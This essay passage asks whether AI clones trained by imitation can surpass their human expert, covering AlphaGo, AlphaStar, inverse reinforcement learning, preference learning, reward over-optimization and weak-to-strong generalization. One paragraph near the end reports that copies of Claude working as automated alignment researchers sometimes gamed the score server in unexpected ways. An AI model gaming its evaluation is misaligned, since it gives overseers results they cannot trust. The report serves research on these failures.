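Unlike low-temperature sampling, this rule can correct a bad habit. Suppose a player chooses the wrong move 60 percent of the time and wins 50 percent of those games, and chooses the right move 40 percent of the time and wins 60 percent of those. He wins 54 percent of his games overall. His win rate is 6 points above that average after the right move and 4 points below it after the wrong one, so training makes the right move more likely even though the player prefers the wrong one.

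The new network won more than 80 percent of its games against the human-trained one. It also won 85 percent against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move while the network used no search. Some of this gain may have come from greater consistency. The network picked each move at random according to the probabilities it assigned, and reinforcement learning tends to concentrate those probabilities on fewer moves. The researchers do not report a match against a human-trained network that always played its most probable move.

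Another network, the value network, learned to predict who would win from a given position. When trained on the 160,000 human games from the server, it had an average squared error of 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones, because it had memorized results. The researchers then trained it on one position from each of over 30 million self-play games. Its error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so it had memorized very little.

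During a game, AlphaGo combined these parts in a search that built a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation started from the current position and repeatedly followed the move with the highest score. A move's score was the average result of earlier simulations that went through it, plus a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* was the probability that the human-trained network gave the move and *N* was how often the search had already tried it. The search therefore began with moves that people would consider and turned to others if those led to poor results. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated it by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of one quick simulated game. After the search, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

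The researchers rated versions of AlphaGo with different parts removed.

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
|---|---|
| Human-trained network, no search | 1517 |
| Human-trained network, search with value network | 2177 |
| Human-trained network, search with simulated games | 2416 |
| Human-trained network, search with both | 2890 |
| Simple pattern-based policy, search with both | 2077 |

Search with simulated games raised the rating of AlphaGo's human-trained network by about 900 points without reinforcement learning. A fast, simple policy, also trained on human games, chose the moves in those simulations, but the rules of Go determined the winner. Adding the value network, which depended on reinforcement learning, raised the rating by another 474 points. Imitation still mattered, since replacing the human-trained network with a simple pattern-based policy lowered the rating by 813 points.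 Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 2908. A version of AlphaGo running on many machines was rated 3140 and beat him 5–0 in their formal match.

Silver and colleagues found that the human-trained network guided the search better than the reinforcement-learned one, even though the latter had won 80 percent of its games. They suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on a single best one. But a value network based on the reinforcement-learned player judged positions better than one based on the human-trained player. The paper gives no ratings for either comparison.

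Predicting human moves more accurately sometimes made AlphaGo play worse when it used search. One version of its move-prediction network averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board. It predicted 57.0 percent of human moves, compared with 55.4 percent for the network AlphaGo actually used. It won 69 percent of its games against that network without search but only 5 percent with search, because it took over ten times as long to process each position.

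### Learning without human games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). The program started with the rules of Go and random moves, and learned by imitating its own search. In each position, the search ran 1,600 simulations to produce move probabilities π, which were usually much better than the network's own probabilities *p*. Training maximized the sum of π log *p* over the moves, which is the objective of behavioral cloning with the search in place of the expert. It also taught the network to predict the winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, so the search it imitated kept improving during training, unlike a fixed record of a human expert's games.

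The researchers also trained an identical network on human games and gave it the same kind of search. This network predicted 54.3 percent of the moves in a set of professional games, while the self-play network predicted 49.0 percent after three days. Yet the self-play program was the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training. According to the paper's table of errors, its network was also better at predicting which professional would win (an error of 0.177 against 0.207), though a sentence in the text has the two reversed. Since both programs used the same kind of search, the difference in strength must have come from what their networks had learned.

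A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5185. Without search, its network reached 3055 by always playing the move to which it gave the highest probability. That was close to the 3144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui using search. A network can evidently learn much of what a search finds, although searching during the game still added over 2,000 points. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, then began to play previously unknown variations more often.

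AlphaGo Master started from human games but passed human players once it also learned from game outcomes and used search. It beat top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues say that expert data may impose a ceiling on a program trained to replicate it, and AlphaGo Zero, a similar program that did not start from human games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. But AlphaGo Master also differed in using hand-designed inputs and simulated games, so its human start may not explain the loss.

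AlphaZero, a 2018 successor, mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi through self-play as well as Go.

### Where self-play needed a human start

In the video game StarCraft II, players build an economy and command hundreds of units in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained a program called AlphaStar to play each of the game's three races (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). It first imitated 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent, then trained further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200.

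The table shows AlphaStar's ratings on the official online ladder before and after 44 days of reinforcement learning.

| Race | Imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Terran | 3947 | 6048 |
| Protoss | 3607 | 6275 |
| Zerg | 3544 | 5835 |

The imitation-only versions of AlphaStar were better than 84 percent of ranked players but about 2,500 rating points below the players whose wins they had copied. Selecting winning games makes weak use of the outcomes, because a win does not show which of thousands of actions helped. Reinforcement learning put AlphaStar above 99.8 percent of ranked players without search. But only the Protoss version had a rating above 6,200, so AlphaStar passed most of its human teachers but not clearly the best of them.

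Human data mattered far more for AlphaStar than for Go programs. In a smaller experiment, a version trained only by reinforcement learning had a test rating of 149, compared with 936 for imitation alone and 1,540 for the full combination. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training steers it away from a strategy that might eventually have been better. To preserve such strategies, the researchers penalized AlphaStar for departing too far from human behavior and sometimes rewarded it for following a human player's building plan.

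### Is human data enough by itself?

There is a good argument that programs could pass people using only human data. A large collection of games contains more good moves than any one player makes, and choosing the move that players most often choose avoids many individual blunders, as it did for ChessFormer. The collection also records who won, so a network can learn to judge positions from the results. Search can then combine likely moves with those judgments to find moves that none of the players would have chosen.

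Two results support much of this. AlphaGo without its value network had learned only from human moves, and it was rated 2416, or about 7 or 8 dan, which is within the range of the players it copied. Allie, the chess network from the previous section, also matched its strongest human opponents once it could search.

Neither program was superhuman, and both relied on more than imitation. AlphaGo's search used the rules of Go to score its simulated games, and Allie's used what the program had learned from recorded wins and losses. Without search or reinforcement learning, AlphaGo's first network and AlphaStar's imitation-only versions were weaker than many of the people they copied. ChessFormer exceeded the players it copied, but only when they were weak. So human records may contain enough information for a program to surpass the people who made them, but none of these experiments reached superhuman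 play by copying moves alone.

### Language models and checkable answers

Developers of language models follow a similar sequence. A base model first learns to predict human text. Reinforcement learning then trains it on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each receives a reward *r* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The advantage of an answer is

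(*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned whether reinforcement learning gives a model any new ability. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, which can reveal abilities that a single attempt usually misses. For example, a model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

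The trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had many. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. One base model produced valid reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it could solve, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success.

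Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce. But training on a stronger model's worked solutions expanded the range of problems a model could solve. The researchers suggest that exploration is harder in language than in games like Go because the space of possible texts is so large.

Some later work supports them. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points, but the base model solved more problems when allowed 64 attempts at each. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such gains using 120 problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised a small model's accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers had the base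 model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This changed about 4 percent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35 percent.

The base model could therefore carry out most of a solution but often made a mistake along the way. A sampling method designed to make it favor its own most probable answers brought no consistent gain on these problems, so reinforcement learning had done more than lower the sampling temperature.

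In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe provide the strongest evidence for new abilities. They trained a network from scratch to shorten strings of letters one rule at a time, for instance by replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching the right final letter within a length limit too short to solve the harder puzzles step by step. The network learned to merge steps, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". Within 16 attempts, it could solve puzzles that the base model (the network before reinforcement learning) rarely solved in 1,024, and the base model solved none on the two hardest levels. A similar experiment, in which an ordinary language model simplified logic circuits, gave the same result.

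The researchers also tried cloning the network's own successful attempts. The network improved faster at first but then stalled, because a successful attempt can contain invalid steps, and cloning copies those too. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures, so it can discourage steps that are more common in failures.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the base models. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, the average reward is 0, so every answer has an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. When they first trained the models on a teacher's solutions to 20 hard problems per round, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base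 models.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that small models that had mastered every step of a task could still fail to learn the whole task if they never produced a complete solution. A little training on combined steps was enough for them to start learning it. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but did not help if the model had seen no combined problems beforehand. The order of training may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model improved both its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) and its chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32). When the model was first fine-tuned on solutions, reinforcement learning improved only pass@1.

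These experiments mostly used small models, so they don't settle how much the strongest models could gain from longer training. But a clone may not need new abilities to exceed its expert. Someone who consults it usually gets one answer, so a model that improves from 26 to 42 percent on the first attempt does the job better, even if it could already have found every solution over many attempts. Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities matters more for how far a clone could eventually surpass its expert.

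### Starting from one expert

None of these programs started as a copy of one person, but the same training rules would apply to one that did. It would start from the expert's record and keep the changes that raised its score. As StarCraft shows, a good starting point helps most when a program would almost never succeed by trial and error alone.

One person's record may give reinforcement learning or search only a narrow range of actions to start from. Suppose a clone takes the right action in some situation 10 percent of the time. A group of eight attempts then includes that action 57 percent of the time, so reinforcement learning will soon have something to reward. If the expert hardly ever takes that action and the clone's probability is 0.1 percent, fewer than one group in a hundred includes it. Search has the same problem, because AlphaGo's bonus is small for moves with a low *P*. Lowering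 a clone's temperature before adding reinforcement learning or search could do harm, because it removes the expert's less common choices before the score can show which are good.

As a clone improves, it also becomes less like the expert it copied. AlphaGo Zero's network became much stronger than the one trained on human games, but it predicted fewer human moves correctly. A builder who wanted to keep an expert's style could penalize departures from it, as AlphaStar's designers did, but the penalty would also discourage the model from correcting the expert's mistakes.

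A clone of a chess player could use all these methods, because the rules of chess determine what position each move leads to and who has won. A therapist's clone cannot compute a client's next reply from rules, and no program can check after a conversation whether the therapy worked.

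## Can a copy improve when nobody can keep score?

How pleased a client is after a coaching session may not match how much the client changes, and nobody knows what the client would have done without the session. AlphaGo improved by learning from the results of its games. A clone of a coach, teacher or therapist has no such results to learn from, so it can't improve that way unless its builder finds another score to train it on. Researchers have mostly tried to get that score from the expert, by working out what the expert was trying to do or by asking the expert which of several attempts is best.

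### Working out the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the expert's behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes them calling the reward function, rather than the policy, the most "transferable definition of the task". A policy copied from a driver covers only situations like the ones the driver met, but a program with the driver's goal of arriving quickly without hitting anything can work out what to do on a new road.

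In a common version, the reward for a situation is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and distance from the car ahead. The program looks for weights that give the expert's behavior at least as much reward as any alternative. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the behavior with the most reward.

This procedure has an obvious weakness if the aim is to exceed the expert, because it assumes that the expert is already doing as well as possible and so favors rewards that make the expert look unbeatable. The method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) guarantees performance close to the expert's, but not above it. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) showed that a program could do substantially better than its expert. Its method requires someone to specify in advance which features are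 good and which are bad, much as Dawes chose the sign of each weight in his equations.

A deeper difficulty is that an expert's behavior doesn't show which of his habits are mistakes. Suppose a coach interrupts every client after half a minute. He may believe that interrupting helps, or he may want clients to talk but be too impatient to let them. Every recording of his sessions fits both explanations, yet a better version of him might interrupt even sooner in the first case and would stop interrupting in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone cannot separate a person's goals from his irrationality, however many situations an observer sees. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve the problem either. A method therefore needs an assumption about how the expert goes wrong,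 and the methods below differ mainly in the assumption they make.

### A helicopter that flew what its pilot intended

In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) assumed that their expert's errors were mostly random. The expert was a pilot who flew aerobatics with a remote-controlled helicopter. Even he could not fly a maneuver perfectly, but his flights were imperfect in different ways, so together they might reveal the maneuver he intended.

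The researchers treated every recorded flight as a distorted copy of a single intended flight:

recorded position = intended position at the matching moment + slow drift + random error.

The program started with a guess at the intended path and matched each moment of each flight to a point on it. It then used the matches to improve the guess, and repeated both steps. The path also had to fit an approximate model of how the helicopter responds to its controls. Averaging the flights second by second would not recover the intended path, because the pilot reached the same point of the maneuver at different times in different flights. The average might also be a path that no helicopter can fly.

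The researchers also added the pilot's knowledge to the program. He knew that a helicopter should stay in one place while it flips, although his own drifted, so they made that a requirement. The program inferred a path rather than a reward, but the researchers then rewarded the controller for staying close to that path.

Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) give a fuller account in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*. They collected about ten demonstrations of each maneuver and typically used the best five or so. The loops the program inferred were rounder and more regular than the pilot's, though nobody had told it that loops should be round. In a maneuver called the tic-toc, the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Paths the researchers wrote by hand for it had failed repeatedly, but the inferred path worked on the first attempt. The pilot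 agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

This is good evidence that a copy of one person can exceed that person at his own task. The comparison rests partly on the pilot's opinion, but the flight records also show that the controller followed the intended path more consistently than he did. Besides copying, the controller benefited from recalculating its commands many times a second and from practice. It was typically 3.29 meters from the intended position during its first complete airshow, and this fell to 1.75 meters after the researchers used data from its flights to correct their model of the helicopter.

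The method also depends on the pilot's errors differing from flight to flight. If five flights each miss the intended height by about 2 meters at random, their average misses it by only about 0.9 meters. But if the pilot always flies a meter too low, all five flights share that error, and the program treats the lower path as the intended one. Only advice from the pilot could correct this, and he would have to know about the error to give it.

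The pilot's errors were mostly in execution, since he knew what a good flip looks like but his hands could not quite produce it. A coach makes some errors of this kind too, such as forgetting to ask a question he always means to ask. But if he is wrong about what helps people, a program that recovers his intentions will recover that mistaken belief too.

### Learning from better and worse attempts

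Ranking an expert's attempts adds information that the attempts alone do not contain. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method on this idea called T-REX. A neural network gives a reward to every situation in an attempt, and *R* is the total for the whole attempt. The network treats the probability that attempt B is better than attempt A as

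*e*^*R*(B) / (*e*^*R*(A) + *e*^*R*(B)).

If A totals 2 and B totals 3, the network gives B a 73 percent chance of being better. Training adjusts the rewards to make the correct rankings as probable as possible. A second program then uses reinforcement learning to maximize the learned reward.

The second program can exceed every attempt in the record because the network learns what makes some attempts better than others. If the better attempts at a walking task go farther, the network may learn to reward distance. It will then give an even higher score to an attempt that goes farther than any in the record.

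Brown and colleagues tested their method, T-REX, on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from a program at different stages of its early training. They ranked the demonstrations by their real scores but hid the on-screen score from the network. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. With recordings of human novices, also ranked by real scores, it beat the best human attempt in three of five games.

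These rankings came from the games' real scores, which a coach lacks. In another test, people paid online watched pairs of the demonstrations and said which was better. Their majority choices agreed with the real scores in only 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Judges can evidently make many mistakes without ruining the learned reward, at least when the mistakes do not all favor the same thing.

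A follow-up method, D-REX, needs no human rankings. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) first trained a clone by behavioral cloning, then made it take some of its actions at random (2, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent in the Atari games). The researchers assumed that more randomness makes play worse, so they ranked the attempts from least to most random and gave them to T-REX. Their expert was a single program whose training they had deliberately stopped early.

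Both papers report the best of three training runs. The two methods learned from different demonstrations, so the table gives the best demonstration for each.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
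| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

D-REX also beat the best demonstration in two simulated walking tasks, which makes eight successes in nine tasks. A copy of one source can therefore exceed it without a score or a human judge, but these sources were weak. Brown and colleagues prove that a program will exceed its expert if

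best possible reward − expert's reward > *d* + 2ε/(1 − γ).

Here ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and *d* measures how far the program's behavior is from the best behavior. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, ε is 0.01 and *d* is negligible, the right side is 2. The program is then guaranteed to beat an expert who falls 5 points short of the best possible reward, but it is not guaranteed to beat one who falls only 1 point short, so the learned reward has to be more accurate to guarantee improvement on a better expert.

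Adding noise also does little to show whether an expert's habits are useful. Suppose a coach opens every session with a compliment, whether or not the client needs one. His clone does the same, but gives fewer compliments as its replies become more random. D-REX would therefore learn to reward compliments, and reinforcement learning might then produce a bot that gives more of them than the coach did. The method assumes that any behavior lost to noise was worth having, so it can't distinguish a competent player's skill from his superstitions. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that in more complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases.

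### Two beyond-expert methods from 2025

*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains from very little data. Its method, Imitation Learning with Double Exploration, learned from only a tenth of the play leading up to the expert's first lost life. The method gives the program three rewards: one for playing so much like the expert that another network can't tell them apart, one for reaching situations that a model trained on the expert's play predicts badly, and one for visiting a wide variety of situations.

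The program beat its expert, again a trained program, on each of six Atari games and averaged 5.33 times the expert's score. When the researchers removed the reward for imitation, the program still averaged 4.71 times the expert's score, while a method that used only an imitation reward averaged 0.37 times. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeking novelty. This works in many Atari games because a player who survives and reaches new parts of the game usually scores more points. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes such a match between novelty and the real goal, and they found smaller improvements in simulated robot tasks. A coaching bot with the same rewards would steer clients toward conversations that the coach had never had, and there is no reason to think these would help.

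The other method does use a score. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) trains a program that sees the situations its experts went through but not their actions. It guesses each action by finding a similar change in its own play. At every step it weighs the experts' example against its own experience, and it learns the value of both from the game's real rewards.

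In a simplified version of Space Invaders, the experts averaged 95 points. The program reached 115 with 15,000 recorded steps of their play, 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000. The experts' influence grew during the first 1.5 million steps of training, then leveled off, and had almost vanished by 5 million. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis had chosen experts that a program learning from the score alone can eventually surpass. The experts' example made learning faster, but the program needed the score to pass them. They also write that exceeding an expert takes some additional signal.

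### Recognizing a better answer

People can often recognize good work they could not have produced. A coach might struggle to write a good reply to a difficult client but see immediately which of two drafts is better. Preference learning uses such choices the way T-REX uses rankings, but people compare answers instead of attempts at a game.

Suppose a coach and his clone each give good replies half the time. If the clone writes two drafts independently, there is a 25 percent chance that both are good and a 50 percent chance that exactly one is. If the coach picks the good draft in 80 percent of the cases where only one is good, the chosen reply is good 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65 percent of the time. A network that learns to predict his choices can then choose in his place, and reinforcement learning can train the clone to write the kind of reply he would choose. Judging single replies is also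 more practical for a coaching bot, because the methods above would all require it to practice on clients.

The best-known early demonstration with text is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. They started with a model trained to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Paid raters compared pairs of summaries, a second model learned to predict the raters' choices, and reinforcement learning trained the first model to write summaries that the second scored highly. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated the human summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

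The result shows that a model trained on people's choices can surpass the human texts it started from. It is weaker evidence about copying a single expert, because thousands of users wrote the summaries, probably in a hurry, and many raters supplied the preferences. The raters' opinions also served as both the training signal and the test. Two years later, OpenAI used the same procedure to train the models that led to ChatGPT to follow instructions of all kinds, and the procedure became a standard part of training chatbots.

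One expert may not have the patience to make enough comparisons to train a neural network. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that networks learning to predict preferences between texts did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Making 2,000 comparisons at one minute each would take a coach 33 hours. In theory, a reward that is a weighted sum of features needs far fewer. Brown and colleagues calculate that each random comparison halves the range of possible weights, so seven would eliminate 99 percent of it.

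### When the learned score is wrong

Even with unlimited patience, a coach can only teach a program his own idea of a good answer. Suppose he rates confident answers too highly. Some confidence is useful, because a client won't act on heavily qualified advice, but too much hides real doubts. Let *c* be an answer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose its benefit to the client is 50 + 4*c* − 0.4*c*², which is highest when *c* is 5. The coach's rating is this benefit plus 3 points for every unit of confidence. His own answers have a confidence of 3.

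| Confidence of the answer | Coach's rating | Benefit to the client |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the coach's own answers) | 67.4 | 58.4 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| 7 | 79.4 | 58.4 |
| 9 | 80.6 | 53.6 |

A little training on these ratings makes the clone better than the coach, because he is too hesitant and gives higher ratings for more confidence. At a confidence of 7, the clone has lost its advantage, and at 9 it is clearly worse than he is. His ratings rise the whole time, so the bot would seem to him to keep improving, and he would rate it above himself, as Goldsmith did with MarshallBoT.

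A learned score can also be wrong in ways that the expert is not. The network is trained on only certain kinds of answers, but reinforcement learning favors whatever scores highest, including answers unlike any that the expert rated. In Pong, the reward that T-REX learned favored long games in which neither side won or lost by much. In Q*bert, T-REX's program learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick absent from the demonstrations. The learned reward was a poor guide to the real score, and although this trick happened to earn real points, another might not.

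Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to write summaries that scored well on a learned prediction of what raters would prefer. Raters liked the summaries more after light training, but with heavier training their actual preference fell while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually they liked the summaries less than those of the model that had only imitated people.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, called over-optimization, by using a large network in place of the human judge. They trained smaller networks, the predictors, to predict the judge's choices, then trained a language model to score highly with the predictors. In a simpler variant, the model wrote many answers and the one with the highest predicted score was kept. In this variant, the judge's score followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's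 usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The judge's score rises at first, peaks when *d* reaches α/(2β), and then falls. Losses from over-optimization were smaller when the predictors were larger or trained on more comparisons.

Builders can limit the damage by penalizing the clone for moving too far from its starting point, as both AlphaStar's developers and Stiennon and colleagues did. They can also ask the coach to rate the trained clone's answers, which exposes tricks that he can recognize as bad. Neither remedy would show builders that they should stop at a confidence of 5, because the coach prefers the answers at 7 and 9. To find that point, they would need to know what happened to the clients.

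## What does the general language model underneath a persona add?

A persona clone can contain knowledge its source expert lacks, even if it receives no data on clients' outcomes. It draws on both the expert's own texts and the base model, which can answer questions outside the expert's field, such as the one MarshallBoT received about utilitarian philosophy.

Very little of a clone can come from the person it copies. One of Hanna's methods for cloning elite chess players starts with a network trained on other people's games, leaves it fixed, and adjusts only 128 numbers for each player. A persona clone is a general language model instructed to answer as the expert would. The model may know more than the expert, and the quality of an answer depends on whether it is based on the model's knowledge or the expert's.

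### Strong models with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a capable model that learns from a less capable one ends up performing no better than it. They trained a small language model, the supervisor, on the correct answers to a task. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels for new examples, including the wrong labels. To see how well the student could have done, they also trained the large model on correct answers.

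They measured the result as the share of the gap that the student recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct answers − supervisor's accuracy).

In one experiment, a strong image-recognition network was trained on labels from an older network that classified 56.6 percent of pictures correctly. The stronger network reached 64.2 percent, compared with 74.9 percent when it was trained on correct labels. It therefore closed 7.6 points, or 42 percent, of the 18.3-point gap between the older network's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels. It had previously learned only from unlabeled images, so it could not have remembered the right answers from people's labels.

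The main experiments used OpenAI's language models. On 22 sets of two-choice questions about topics such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2, a 2019 model. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors gained almost nothing, but students closer in size to their supervisors could recover more than 40 percent. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. That task is the most like coaching, where the quality of an answer also depends largely on human judgment.

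Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the student learned before it was trained on the supervisor's labels. It already had most of the ability it needed, so the labels only had to indicate which task to perform. They drew out more of this ability by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80.

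Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a later test with two small open models. Two human researchers spent seven days refining earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Copies of the company's model Claude then worked as researchers for five more days and recovered 97 percent. However, the copies could submit their attempts to a server, and the scores it returned guided their search for a method. Anthropic also found that they sometimes gamed the score in unexpected ways, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results vanished in production. The experiment shows how much ability weak labels can leave unused, but a builder with only one expert's opinions has no such server to score attempts.

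### Which mistakes the student copies

The students in these experiments copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 80, they must share at least 10 wrong answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so.

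Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of mistake the supervisor made, using science questions and simple classifiers. In one version, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce every error, and it hardly improved on its supervisor. In another, they randomly flipped correct labels until the labels were no more accurate than the first supervisor's. The student became substantially more accurate than the labels it was trained on. When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor the student could copy, the student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. Goldberg's equations also removed a clinician's noise but kept the clinician's weights.

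Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into a formula for tasks with numerical answers, where the error is the average squared distance from the truth. Under certain assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 6, the student's error is at most 4.

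The proof works like Pythagoras's theorem, with each possible set of answers treated as a point. Training moves the student to the point closest to the supervisor among all the points it can reach. If the truth is also within reach, and the student can reach every point on a straight line between any two reachable points, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes the result as showing that whatever part of the supervisor's answers the student fails to reproduce was part of the supervisor's error.

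Disagreement helps less when the student also cannot represent part of the truth. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a simple linear student's improvement over its supervisor equals the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent, minus the part of the truth that the student cannot represent. They give an example with two groups of supervisors, each with an average error of 5. A student of one group has an error of 3, and a student of the other has an error of 6. The difference depends only on whether the student can learn its supervisors' largest error.

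Li and Cai also prove that a builder may be unable to tell which case applies. They construct two situations in which the supervisors give identical answers and the students learn identical things, but the correct answers differ. Learning from one of the supervisors reduces the error by 3 in the first situation and increases it by 1 in the second. The builder can tell the situations apart only with some of the correct answers.

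These results are not encouraging for a persona clone. A large language model can represent almost any mistake that a person makes in writing, so it could copy most of the expert's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations for the student's advantage, including penalties that keep the student's solution simple and stopping its training early. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the training examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, but identifying that moment required the correct answers.

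Later theoretical work found a similar pattern. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyzed a small neural network that learned from a simpler one. With plentiful data, the student network corrected wrong labels early in training, but too much training could then make it worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training the student for too long, and concludes that the supervisor's quality is still one of the main limits on the student's performance. Training a clone on more of an expert's transcripts, or for more passes through them, may therefore make it imitate the expert more closely but answer less accurately.

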